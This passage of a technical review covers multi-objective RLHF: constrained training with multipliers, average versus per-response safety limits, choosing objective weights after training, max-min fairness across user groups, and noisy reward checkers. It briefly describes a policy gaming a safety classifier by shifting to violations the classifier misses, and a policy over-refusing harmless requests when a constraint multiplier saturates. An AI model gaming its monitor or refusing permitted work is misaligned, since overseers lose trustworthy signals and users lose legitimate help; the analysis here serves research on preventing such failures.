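The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a reference score that averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, the reference score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, they fitted a surface to the reference score across both rewards. The best pair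 of reward values differed from the two values at which the score had peaked in the separate runs.

The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers could become negative, so exceeding a proxy point counted against the policy. This method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers tuned those weights with ten runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Maximising the sum of the rewards with a cap on each was less stable and worked less well.

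Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results, so this method depends on a good reference score. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run, which saved computation, but they caution that the range of plausible thresholds was small enough for the first guesses to include a good one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and used the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

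### Limits in GRPO

Both studies used PPO. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the multiplier, just as it cancelled the small weight on the negative-answer reward. If every answer in a group is right, a length multiplier of 0.001 has the same effect on that group as a multiplier of 1.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO does before applying its weights. A cost is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so each threshold is the maximum share of responses allowed to break the rule. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to one.

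They tested the method on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Correctness, format and giving a whole-number answer were limits, and brevity was the reward to maximise. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| PPO with limits | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
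| GRPO with limits, summed first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| GRPO with limits, normalised first | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

The 7B model trained with GDPO lost accuracy in exchange for very short answers, and the limit on correctness prevented most of that loss. But the table has only one GDPO result at each size, and a heavier weight on correctness might have narrowed the gap. Normalising before summing mattered about as much as having limits, since the version that summed first was less accurate than GDPO on the two larger models.

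LACONIC uses correctness as the reward and length as the limit. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, while its average response shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. Part of the reduction probably came from cutting off training responses at about 4,000 tokens, because plain GRPO with the same cut-off also shortened the average response, to 3,484 tokens, with 48.4% accuracy.

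When Liu, Zhao and colleagues also rewarded responses for being further under the budget, the responses shrank to almost nothing early in training. They also capped the multiplier so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. LACONIC sums the reward and cost before normalising, so its multiplier has the cancellation problem described above, but training still brought the average length close to each budget they tried.

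### What a limit can and cannot prevent

The main argument for a limit is that a large gain on other criteria can't make up for violating it. If a policy falls below its safety threshold, constrained training should reject it however helpful it is. Unlike a fixed weight, a limit also stops rewarding further safety gains once the policy meets the threshold.

The multiplier is finite at every step, so training can end with a limit still broken. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model with a target of 99% compliance for staying on the drivable area. Compliance in real scenes rose from 78.9% to 92.8%, which was better than with any of their fixed weights but well short of the target. Making the reward zero after any serious violation gave lower compliance, 80.0%, because a response with one violation then scores no better than one with several.

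A threshold can also be impossible to meet. The usual theory assumes Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. If none does, the multiplier keeps rising and the main reward hardly counts. Even a reachable threshold can reduce accuracy. Cutting LACONIC's budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 lowered it from 50.3% to 47.1%. The Lagrangian method in Lu and Jiang's comparison also didn't always prevent interference.

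Multipliers can also oscillate. For example, with the earlier pair of responses that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), a developer might want to maximise the second reward while the first averages at least 0.5. The best policy gives each response half the time. But when λ is below 1, the policy does best by always giving the first response, which breaks the limit and raises λ. Once λ passes 1, the policy does best by always giving the second response, and λ falls again, so the even split appears only as an average over time.

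Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard guarantees cover this average, but developers deploy the last policy. A KL penalty reduces the swings, and their method reduces them further by predicting the next gradient before each update. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can set every response's probability freely, and to a policy near the best one if the policy is a neural network. Small steps may be enough in simple cases, since LACONIC's average length settled near the budget without this prediction.

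Because of these difficulties, a limit works best when improving on a criterion past a known level adds little value, as with length or format. Correctness rarely has such a level. Girgis and colleagues say that their correctness threshold is only a target to stop the policy from sacrificing accuracy for brevity.

### Average limits and per-response limits

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They settled for a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response.

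A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets the limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They found the same problem in trained models. Safe RLHF gave Alpaca-7B an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit, yet 9.4% of its responses had a cost above zero. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average was −6.9 and 23.3% of responses were above zero.

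RePO replaces each cost with max(cost, 0), so a response gains nothing from being safer than the threshold. This reduced the share of unsafe responses to 3.9% and 8.5%. RePO also made the original models slightly more helpful, whereas Safe RLHF made them less helpful. The same cost model guided training and measured the unsafe shares, but GPT-4 also found RePO safer on mostly different prompts, judging 72.0% of its responses safe compared with 51.2% of Alpaca-7B's.

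Limiting the share of violations, as Girgis and colleagues do, prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. But it counts mild and catastrophic violations equally, and a 1% limit still allows up to 10,000 violations in a million responses. A conditioned reward sets priorities within each response but doesn't guarantee any particular rate of compliance.

### When the constraint signal is wrong

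The multiplier is adjusted using the measured rate of violations, which can differ from the true rate. Suppose the limit is 2% unsafe responses, and a safety classifier catches 60% of unsafe responses with no false alarms. If 3% of responses are unsafe, the measured rate is only 1.8%. The multiplier then falls when it should rise, so training puts less weight on safety even though the policy is over the limit.

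In general, if v is the true violation rate,

measured rate = true-positive rate × v + false-positive rate × (1 − v)

The multiplier stops moving when the measured rate equals the threshold d, which happens at

v = (d − false-positive rate) / J

where J is Youden's index. For a 2% limit:

| Violations caught | False alarms | True rate at which the multiplier settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
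| 60% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 3% | None |
| 20% | 0% | 10.0% |

In the fourth row, the classifier reports at least 3% even if every response is safe. The multiplier therefore rises to its ceiling, and the policy may start refusing harmless requests to avoid false alarms.

The formula assumes that the error rates stay constant, as they do when errors are random. If the classifier misses a particular kind of violation, such as harmful advice in polite language, the policy can meet the limit by switching to that kind. The share of violations caught might then fall from 60% to 20%, and the true violation rate could rise from 3.3% to 10% while the measured rate stayed at 2%. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only 85.9% in the third, though the test data also changed between rounds.

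Per-response limits are more sensitive to random error than average limits. Suppose a response has a true cost of −1 and the cost model adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The measured cost is 1 or −3, which averages −1, so an average limit is unaffected. But max(cost, 0) is 1 or 0, so this safe response appears to exceed the limit by 0.5 on average. RePO's penalty never falls, so these errors keep raising it towards its maximum.

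One safeguard is to test the finished policy before release. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses held-out data to calculate an upper bound on the policy's cost and returns "No Solution Found" if the bound is above the limit. This protects against accepting a policy that appears to meet the limit only because of a lucky sample. But if the same faulty classifier scores the held-out responses, it will miss the same violations, so people would need to label at least some of those responses.

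## What can be done when the right trade-off is unknown or differs between people?

A limit only helps if someone knows what level is acceptable. Often nobody does, or the answer depends on the user. For example, a beginner may want every step of a proof and an expert only two lines. Developers can choose the balance after training, so that it can differ between users. If one policy has to serve everyone, they can instead train it to do as well as possible for the group or objective it serves worst.

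### Choosing the balance after training

A policy trained on one set of weights concentrates on responses that score well under those weights, so it offers fewer good responses when the weights change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a version of this by comparing such a policy with an idealised system that keeps a wide range of responses and picks the best one after learning the weights. Real systems only approximate that ideal, and the argument for choosing later does not apply if the weights never change.

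One early approximation was to average models. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), developers train one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_dθ_d

Here θₖ is the full list of parameters of the model trained on reward k, and the λs are non-negative and add to one. Changing the λs gives a new model without further training.

Averaging two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1, but averaging these parameters gives a = b = 0, so the network always outputs zero. Interpolation therefore assumes that the models are linearly connected, meaning that performance stays high along the straight line between their parameters. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are usually expected to stay close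 enough for this to hold, and *Rewarded soups* reports supporting experiments on several large tasks. Longer training could still move the models further apart, so developers should test some of the averaged models before relying on them.

Preference-conditioned training produces a single model that takes the desired reward weights in its prompt. One method, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), fine-tunes the model on examples that include the preferences and their weights. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared RiC with other methods on Qwen3-8B, using rewards for helpfulness and humour. RiC took 3.4 hours to train, while training separate models for different weights with reinforcement learning took 144 hours.

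A third method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), trains one model per objective and combines their probabilities for each next token:

p(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂ × … × p_d(token)^w_d

Suppose one model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At equal weights, the formula gives A a probability of 0.6. If the second model had given A only 0.001, the formula would give A about 0.09, whereas a simple average would give it 0.45. Any model with enough weight can therefore nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability.

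The formula follows from the KL penalty, under which the best policy for reward rₖ is the reference model reweighted by exp(rₖ/β). Raising these policies to powers w₁, …, w_d that add to one, then multiplying them, reweights the reference model by exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d)/β), which gives the best policy for the weighted sum. This is exact for whole responses, but MOD only approximates it because it rescales at every token. MOD also has to run every model at once. In the same comparison, it took 0.12 seconds per token, while RiC took 0.05.

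### A few models that cover every weighting

Even when changing the weights is cheap, somebody has to check how the resulting models behave. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every set of weights. Their requirement is that, for any weights w, some model in the portfolio satisfies

score under w ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible score under w − δ

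where ε and δ are the losses the developer will accept. A small portfolio can be enough because a model trained for one set of weights is usually close to optimal for similar ones.

Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weights and trains a model for each grid point unless it can show that an existing model is good enough there. It can often show this because the best possible score is a convex function of the weights. Suppose the best score is 0.9 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.8 with all the weight on brevity. At equal weights, the best score can't be higher than their average, 0.85. If an existing model scores 0.82 there, it is within 4% of the best, and PALM skips that point. At the end, PALM removes redundant models.

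The theorem bounds the size of the portfolio:

number of models ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

Here d is the number of rewards, and μ and α set the precision, with ε at most 2μ. With μ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and two rewards, the bound is about 560 models. With four rewards, it is about 86 million. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller. The table shows the largest one for each task, and the gap is the biggest shortfall on any tested weights compared with a policy optimised for those weights:

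| Task | Rewards | Policies tried | Policies kept | Gap with PALM | Gap with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Assistant | 3 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

For the safety and assistant tasks, each policy was a setting of MOD, so trying one required no training. The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because PALM could choose from spare policies and the evenly spaced portfolios could not. Kim and colleagues also ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, trying about as many policies, and the HelpSteer gap was 9.8%. Most of the improvement on that task therefore came from the search and pruning, and the rest from PALM's grid.

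One of the paper's examples shows why even spacing can waste a place in the portfolio. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the policy with equal weights answered that it is not, which was almost the same answer as one of the two extremes gave. PALM's third policy, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, answered that people generally consider it wrong.

However, the guarantee covers only the weighted total. The two earlier policies that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), for example, form a perfect portfolio by this definition, because a balanced policy at (0.5, 0.5) never has a higher weighted total than the better of the two. Someone who gives the objectives equal weight may still want the balanced one. The percentages also depend on where each reward's zero lies, so they aren't comparable between tasks.

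### Adjusting the weights while the response is written

MATO needs no training and no reward models. For each objective, the user writes a short description, such as "use concise language". MATO then compares the model's token probabilities with and without that description:

reward of a token for objective k = β × log(probability with description k / probability without it)

Adding these rewards over the text so far gives a running total Rₖ for each objective. Before every new token, MATO adjusts the user's initial weights:

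new weight of k ∝ initial weight of k × exp(−Rₖ/τ)

Objectives with low totals gain weight. If two objectives start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73 with τ = 1. With τ = 10, the weights barely change, to 0.48 and 0.52.

MATO combines the distributions for the separate descriptions with MOD's product formula, and multiplies the result by the distribution from a prompt that lists every objective. It then makes 80 small updates that exaggerate the difference from the unprompted model, and uses KL penalties to limit the change.

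Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o scored every response from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the share of responses that scored at least 3 on all four, followed by the average of the lowest score. OPAD also steers the token probabilities but treats all the preferences as one signal:

| Model | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
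|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19%, 1.64 | 25%, 1.80 | 27%, 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31%, 2.00 | 36%, 1.88 | 39%, 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66%, 2.96 | 68%, 3.10 | 73%, 3.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70%, 3.23 | 74%, 3.39 | 75%, 3.42 |

MATO scored highest throughout, but on Qwen3-8B its lead over OPAD is too small to mean much. The changing weights explain only part of the gains. On a subset of the questions with the smallest model, fixing the weights lowered the share from 27% to 26% and the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.80. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, or 0.12 to 0.15 when it ran the prompts in parallel.

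MATO's rewards depend on how well the model understands each description. If a model takes "accessible" to mean "cheerful", MATO will push it towards cheerfulness. The running totals can also drift apart in a long response. With two equally weighted objectives and τ = 1, a gap of 5 would give one of them more than 99% of the weight. The researchers found that the way MATO adds up the rewards affects the quality of those rewards and needs more study.

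*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a related method that models decoding as a game between the objectives. The paper proves that the game has a unique equilibrium and that the algorithm is stable when the rewards are noisy. This stability limits how much an error in the rewards can change the result, but doesn't correct the error.

People who can't state their weights may still recognise an answer they like. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a suitable policy offering k responses wins at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any policy that offers one, or 75% with three responses. The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each write one response. At a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins 1/(k + 1) of the time and can't win more often by switching to another policy.

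### Training for the worst-off group

Sometimes one policy has to serve everyone, for instance because the developer can't tell which group a user belongs to. Averaging users' preferences then favours the majority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness comes from the training objective itself, so fixes after deployment don't address the cause.

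Suppose 80% of users (group A) prefer detailed answers and 20% (group B) prefer short ones. Policy X writes detailed answers and policy Y writes short ones:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Average over users | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| X 25% of the time, Y 75% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

X has the highest average, but the mixture has the highest minimum. Max-min training looks for the policy with the highest minimum.

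This is equivalent to a game. A weighted average of the groups' rewards can't be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when that group has all the weight. The minimum is therefore the lowest value that an adversary could produce by choosing the weights:

max over policies of min(R_A, R_B) = max over policies of min over weights of (w_A R_A + w_B R_B)

*MPO* (2025) uses the same link between max-min training and the weighted sum. If the policy always follows X, the adversary puts all the weight on group B, which makes Y the better choice. If the policy always follows Y, group A is worst off, so the adversary moves the weight there. At equilibrium, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, X and Y tie with a weighted sum of 0.6, and the policy mixes X and Y so that both groups get 0.6.

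Because the set of achievable averages is convex, the max-min policy always maximises the weighted sum for some fixed weights. Training against the adversary is a way to find those weights, much as adjusting a multiplier is a way to find the right weight for a limit, and both can make training oscillate. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that classical convergence guarantees don't directly apply to language models, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and learned value estimates are only approximate.

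If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, max-min is a poor choice in this example. Serving X to group A and Y to group B gives them 0.9 and 0.7, which is better for both groups than the mixture.

### From MaxMin-RLHF to its successors

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought this objective to language models. The method first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at every policy update, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a PPO step to increase that group's reward.

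In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model trained on both predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority but only 42% for the minority, worse than chance. A policy trained on that reward model beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%.

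The evaluation used only 50 test prompts, so chance could move each of these win rates by about 14 points. The baselines also used a single reward model for everyone, while max-min used one per group. Some of the gain may therefore come from modelling the groups separately rather than from maximising the minimum.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the idea to DPO and related methods. (They also abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with Group Relative Policy Optimization.) It minimises the largest loss of any group. After each training example, the weight of that example's group changes:

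new weight of group g ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss × N/N_g)

N is the size of the dataset and N_g is the size of the group, so small groups don't lose out just because the algorithm samples them less often. The researchers proved that the average of the parameters over training approaches the best solution when the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only the model's last layer.

The researchers trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method gave more weight to the two countries on which the model did worst, and it improved the worst country's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary training. Because the prompt included the country, the model could learn a different answer for each one, so the experiment tests whether every group gets enough training rather than whether one answer can satisfy them all. They say their method offers little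 advantage when the groups are equally large and hard to learn.

Group-specific reward models also need enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, let the groups share a layer of the reward model, so that the majority's data can help with preferences that both groups have in common. The table gives the minority's average score on mathematics problems, where the minority wanted elaborate explanations and the majority short ones, but both valued correct answers:

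| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.415. Sharing a layer helped when the minority was small but hurt once the minority made up 15% of the data, perhaps because two heads on one layer can't represent everything that separate models can. The MaxMin-RLHF scores fall and then rise again as the minority grows, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On a film-review task, sharing a layer helped at every minority size tested, from 1% to 20% of the data.

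Training a model to maximise the lowest group's reward may not give the best result for the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) trained models to match the opinions of people in different countries, and this method consistently left the worst-off group with a lower score than adaptive weights did. One possible reason is that it uses only one group's reward at a time and leaves out information from the others that could help the model learn. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also found that weights based on each group's past results gave the fairest outcomes, but it tested only one small model on multiple-choice questions.

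### When the minimum is a poor guide

Max-min compares one group's score with another's, but preference data determines each reward model's scores only up to an added constant. If group B's reward model scored everything 0.4 higher, X would score (0.9, 0.7) and Y (0.5, 1.1). The max-min policy would then use X 75% of the time instead of 25%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

One option is to measure each group's improvement over the reference model, or its shortfall from a policy trained for that group alone. Both measures cancel any constant added to that group's reward. They can still give different results for which group is worst off, so the developer has to decide which comparison is fair.

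The minimum also may not reflect large losses. If accuracy on hard problems can't rise above 0.3, safety could fall from 0.99 to 0.3 without changing the minimum. A limit protects an objective like safety better. Max-min would also choose a policy that gives two groups 0.60 each over one that gives them 0.95 and 0.59. Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the worst-case objective with the average to avoid such choices. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case of a family of rules, some of which give less priority to low scores. For example, the harmonic mean scores the second policy higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.60 for the first.

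Noise is a more serious problem for max-min training. The coin-flip reward from the discussion of adaptive weights averages 0.5 whatever the policy does. Once every other objective is above 0.5, the adversary puts all its weight on the coin flip, and the policy gets no training signal to improve the other objectives. Fixed weights would still reward improvement on them.

The same thing can happen with groups. If one group's preference labels are random, its DPO loss can't fall below about 0.69 on average. Suppose another group's loss is 0.4 and η is 0.01. If the losses stayed at those levels, the method by Ramesh and colleagues would increase the random group's weight relative to the other group's about 19-fold in 1,000 steps.

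Keeping the weights close to a chosen starting point, as MATO does, limits the damage. Subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach would fix the problem in principle, but estimating that loss takes a separate training run for each group. A high loss alone doesn't show whether a group's preferences are hard to learn or its labels are unreliable. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help distinguish these, since a group with consistent preferences should mostly repeat its choices.

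## How much do errors in the reward damage training?

Most checkers are right far more often than a coin-flip reward. The damage from their remaining mistakes depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause them. If it can, the mistakes may halt progress or wipe out the skill the developers wanted. Otherwise, they mostly slow training down.

### Random errors shrink the reward

For a checker that returns 0 or 1, Youden's index can also be written as

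J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect checker and negative if wrong responses earn the reward more often than right ones.

Suppose a checker rewards 20% of wrong responses (its false-positive rate) and rejects 30% of right ones (its false-negative rate), so J is 0.5. A right response then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. For any random errors,

average measured reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

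The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining term points in the right direction but is only J times as large as it would be without reward errors.

If the total includes other rewards, this has the same effect as lowering the reward's weight. In the original mathematics example, a long right answer and a short wrong one both scored 2. With this checker, and exact rewards for length and format, the long right answer averages 1.7 and the short wrong one 2.2. Random errors in the correctness reward therefore make training favour short answers, even though the errors are unrelated to length.

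### When learning slows, stops or reverses

*Rate or Fate?* works out what GRPO does with a single noisy reward. Right responses have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, by a gap of J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

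where η is the learning rate. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts without direction, and if J is below 0, right answers die out. On this account, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The paper estimates that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. For the checker above, the formula gives the same result if the policy is right half the time. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, the errors also raise σ from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap shrinks to about a third of its size without errors. Training on hard problems therefore takes closer to three times as many steps.

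The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They trained for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
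| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. The claim about the final result is harder to judge, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and training was too short to show whether any would have caught up. With a KL penalty, they wouldn't catch up even in theory, because the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model, and a lower J weakens the pull of the reward.

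The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ. Gupta and Joshi conclude from them that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, but the formula suggests that this depends on how hard the problems are. At 13% accuracy, σ is 0.19 with only the false negatives and 0.44 with only the false positives, so the policy learns faster from the checker that rejects too much. At 50% accuracy the two values of σ are equal, and above that the policy should learn faster from the checker that accepts too much.

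### Can a model learn from rewards that are 40% wrong?

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues' *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward of every response to a random share of the problems. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the problems, which gives a J of 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed only when they flipped the rewards for half of the problems, which gives a J of 0.

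Other models tolerate fewer errors. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the J of 0.4 at that flip rate predicts only slower learning.

The rise from 5% to 72% also overstates what Qwen learned from the noisy rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking answers. That model peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew too long to finish. Most of the improvement therefore came from bringing out reasoning that the model could already do. Clean rewards peaked 5.6 points above 70.21%, and noisy rewards peaked 1.8 points above it. This is a rough comparison of single peaks, but it makes 40% noise look much more harmful.

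Qwen models may also have been trained on problems from MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi cite this result and another in which entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Researchers still disagree about why the score rose, but the gain makes MATH-500 a poor test of how much reward noise a Qwen model can tolerate.

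### Flipping a group or a single response

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together because they expected flipping individual responses' rewards to do even less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found signs that individual flips do more harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and tested it on 90 other problems.

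Flipping all the test results in a group with a probability of 20% left the model's scores late in training within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890, though the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% the loss was 2.0 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. Flipping results for individual responses did more damage at a much lower rate. With 10% flips, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for clean rewards, although the 0.864 is based on only two runs.

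Flipping all the rewards in a group exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value, so flipping 10% of groups leaves 80% of the signal. Flipping rewards individually also changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If the policy earns a 0-or-1 reward 90% of the time, flipping 10% of individual rewards leaves only about 62% of the signal.

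The two kinds of flip also differ when all the responses in a group are right. Flipping every reward has no effect, because the rewards are still tied. Flipping only one reward in a group of eight gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65. Such errors average out over many groups but make each update noisier.

### Wrong labels can do more harm than flipped rewards

A wrong answer key causes the same reward error every time the model sees the question, whereas a random flip of the reward affects only one of those times. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that earlier work underestimated the harm from wrong labels because many of the labels it counted as wrong were right.

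They re-examined a dataset from *Spurious Rewards*, an earlier study in which the labels were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had supposedly got wrong. They checked 20 examples by hand and found that 8 of the labels were correct. Sometimes the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the checker failed to match an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, and compared the labels with these answers using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge. They removed 16.4% of the data as a result, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100.

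Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these labels with GRPO scored lower than the same model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (both math competitions). It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. When the labels were random numbers, the model did worse than before training.

The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. "Destructive" is a strong word for a 1.5-point loss, but Zhu and Kang also found large losses from ordinary human mistakes. They had to correct 372 of the 600 examples they took from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

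Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards themselves, so the discovery of correct labels doesn't undermine their results. Zhu and Kang instead object to the study because rule-based checkers make the same mistake each time rather than flipping rewards at random. The study's published curves also cover only 150 steps of 128 problems, or at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so the policy was unlikely to be trained on the same wrong reward twice.

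Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why some wrong labels damage training more than others. They call a wrong label inactive if none of the policy's responses match it. All the responses then score zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. An active label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives, so training reinforces it. The labels in the Zhu and Kang experiment were the model's own mistakes, and the model earned 149% more reward from them than from correct labels.

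Inactive labels, which are wrong labels that the model is unlikely to write, also damage training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, some with labels of this kind. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, and with 50% wrong it averaged 36.1%. It scored 24.8% before this training.

Training on random numbers as labels left Zhu and Kang's model worse than it was before training, although these labels would also seem to be inactive. One possible reason is that a chance match has a large effect. If only one response in a group of 16 matches the label, its advantage is 3.9, regardless of its reasoning.

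Model families also differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models could still handle new problems when nearly all the labels were corrupted, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. A checker decided which answers were wrong, so some of the replacement labels may have been right, as some were in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

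### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, studied systematic errors by adding one flaw at a time to their exact checker for sums of decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker. Training went one of four ways:

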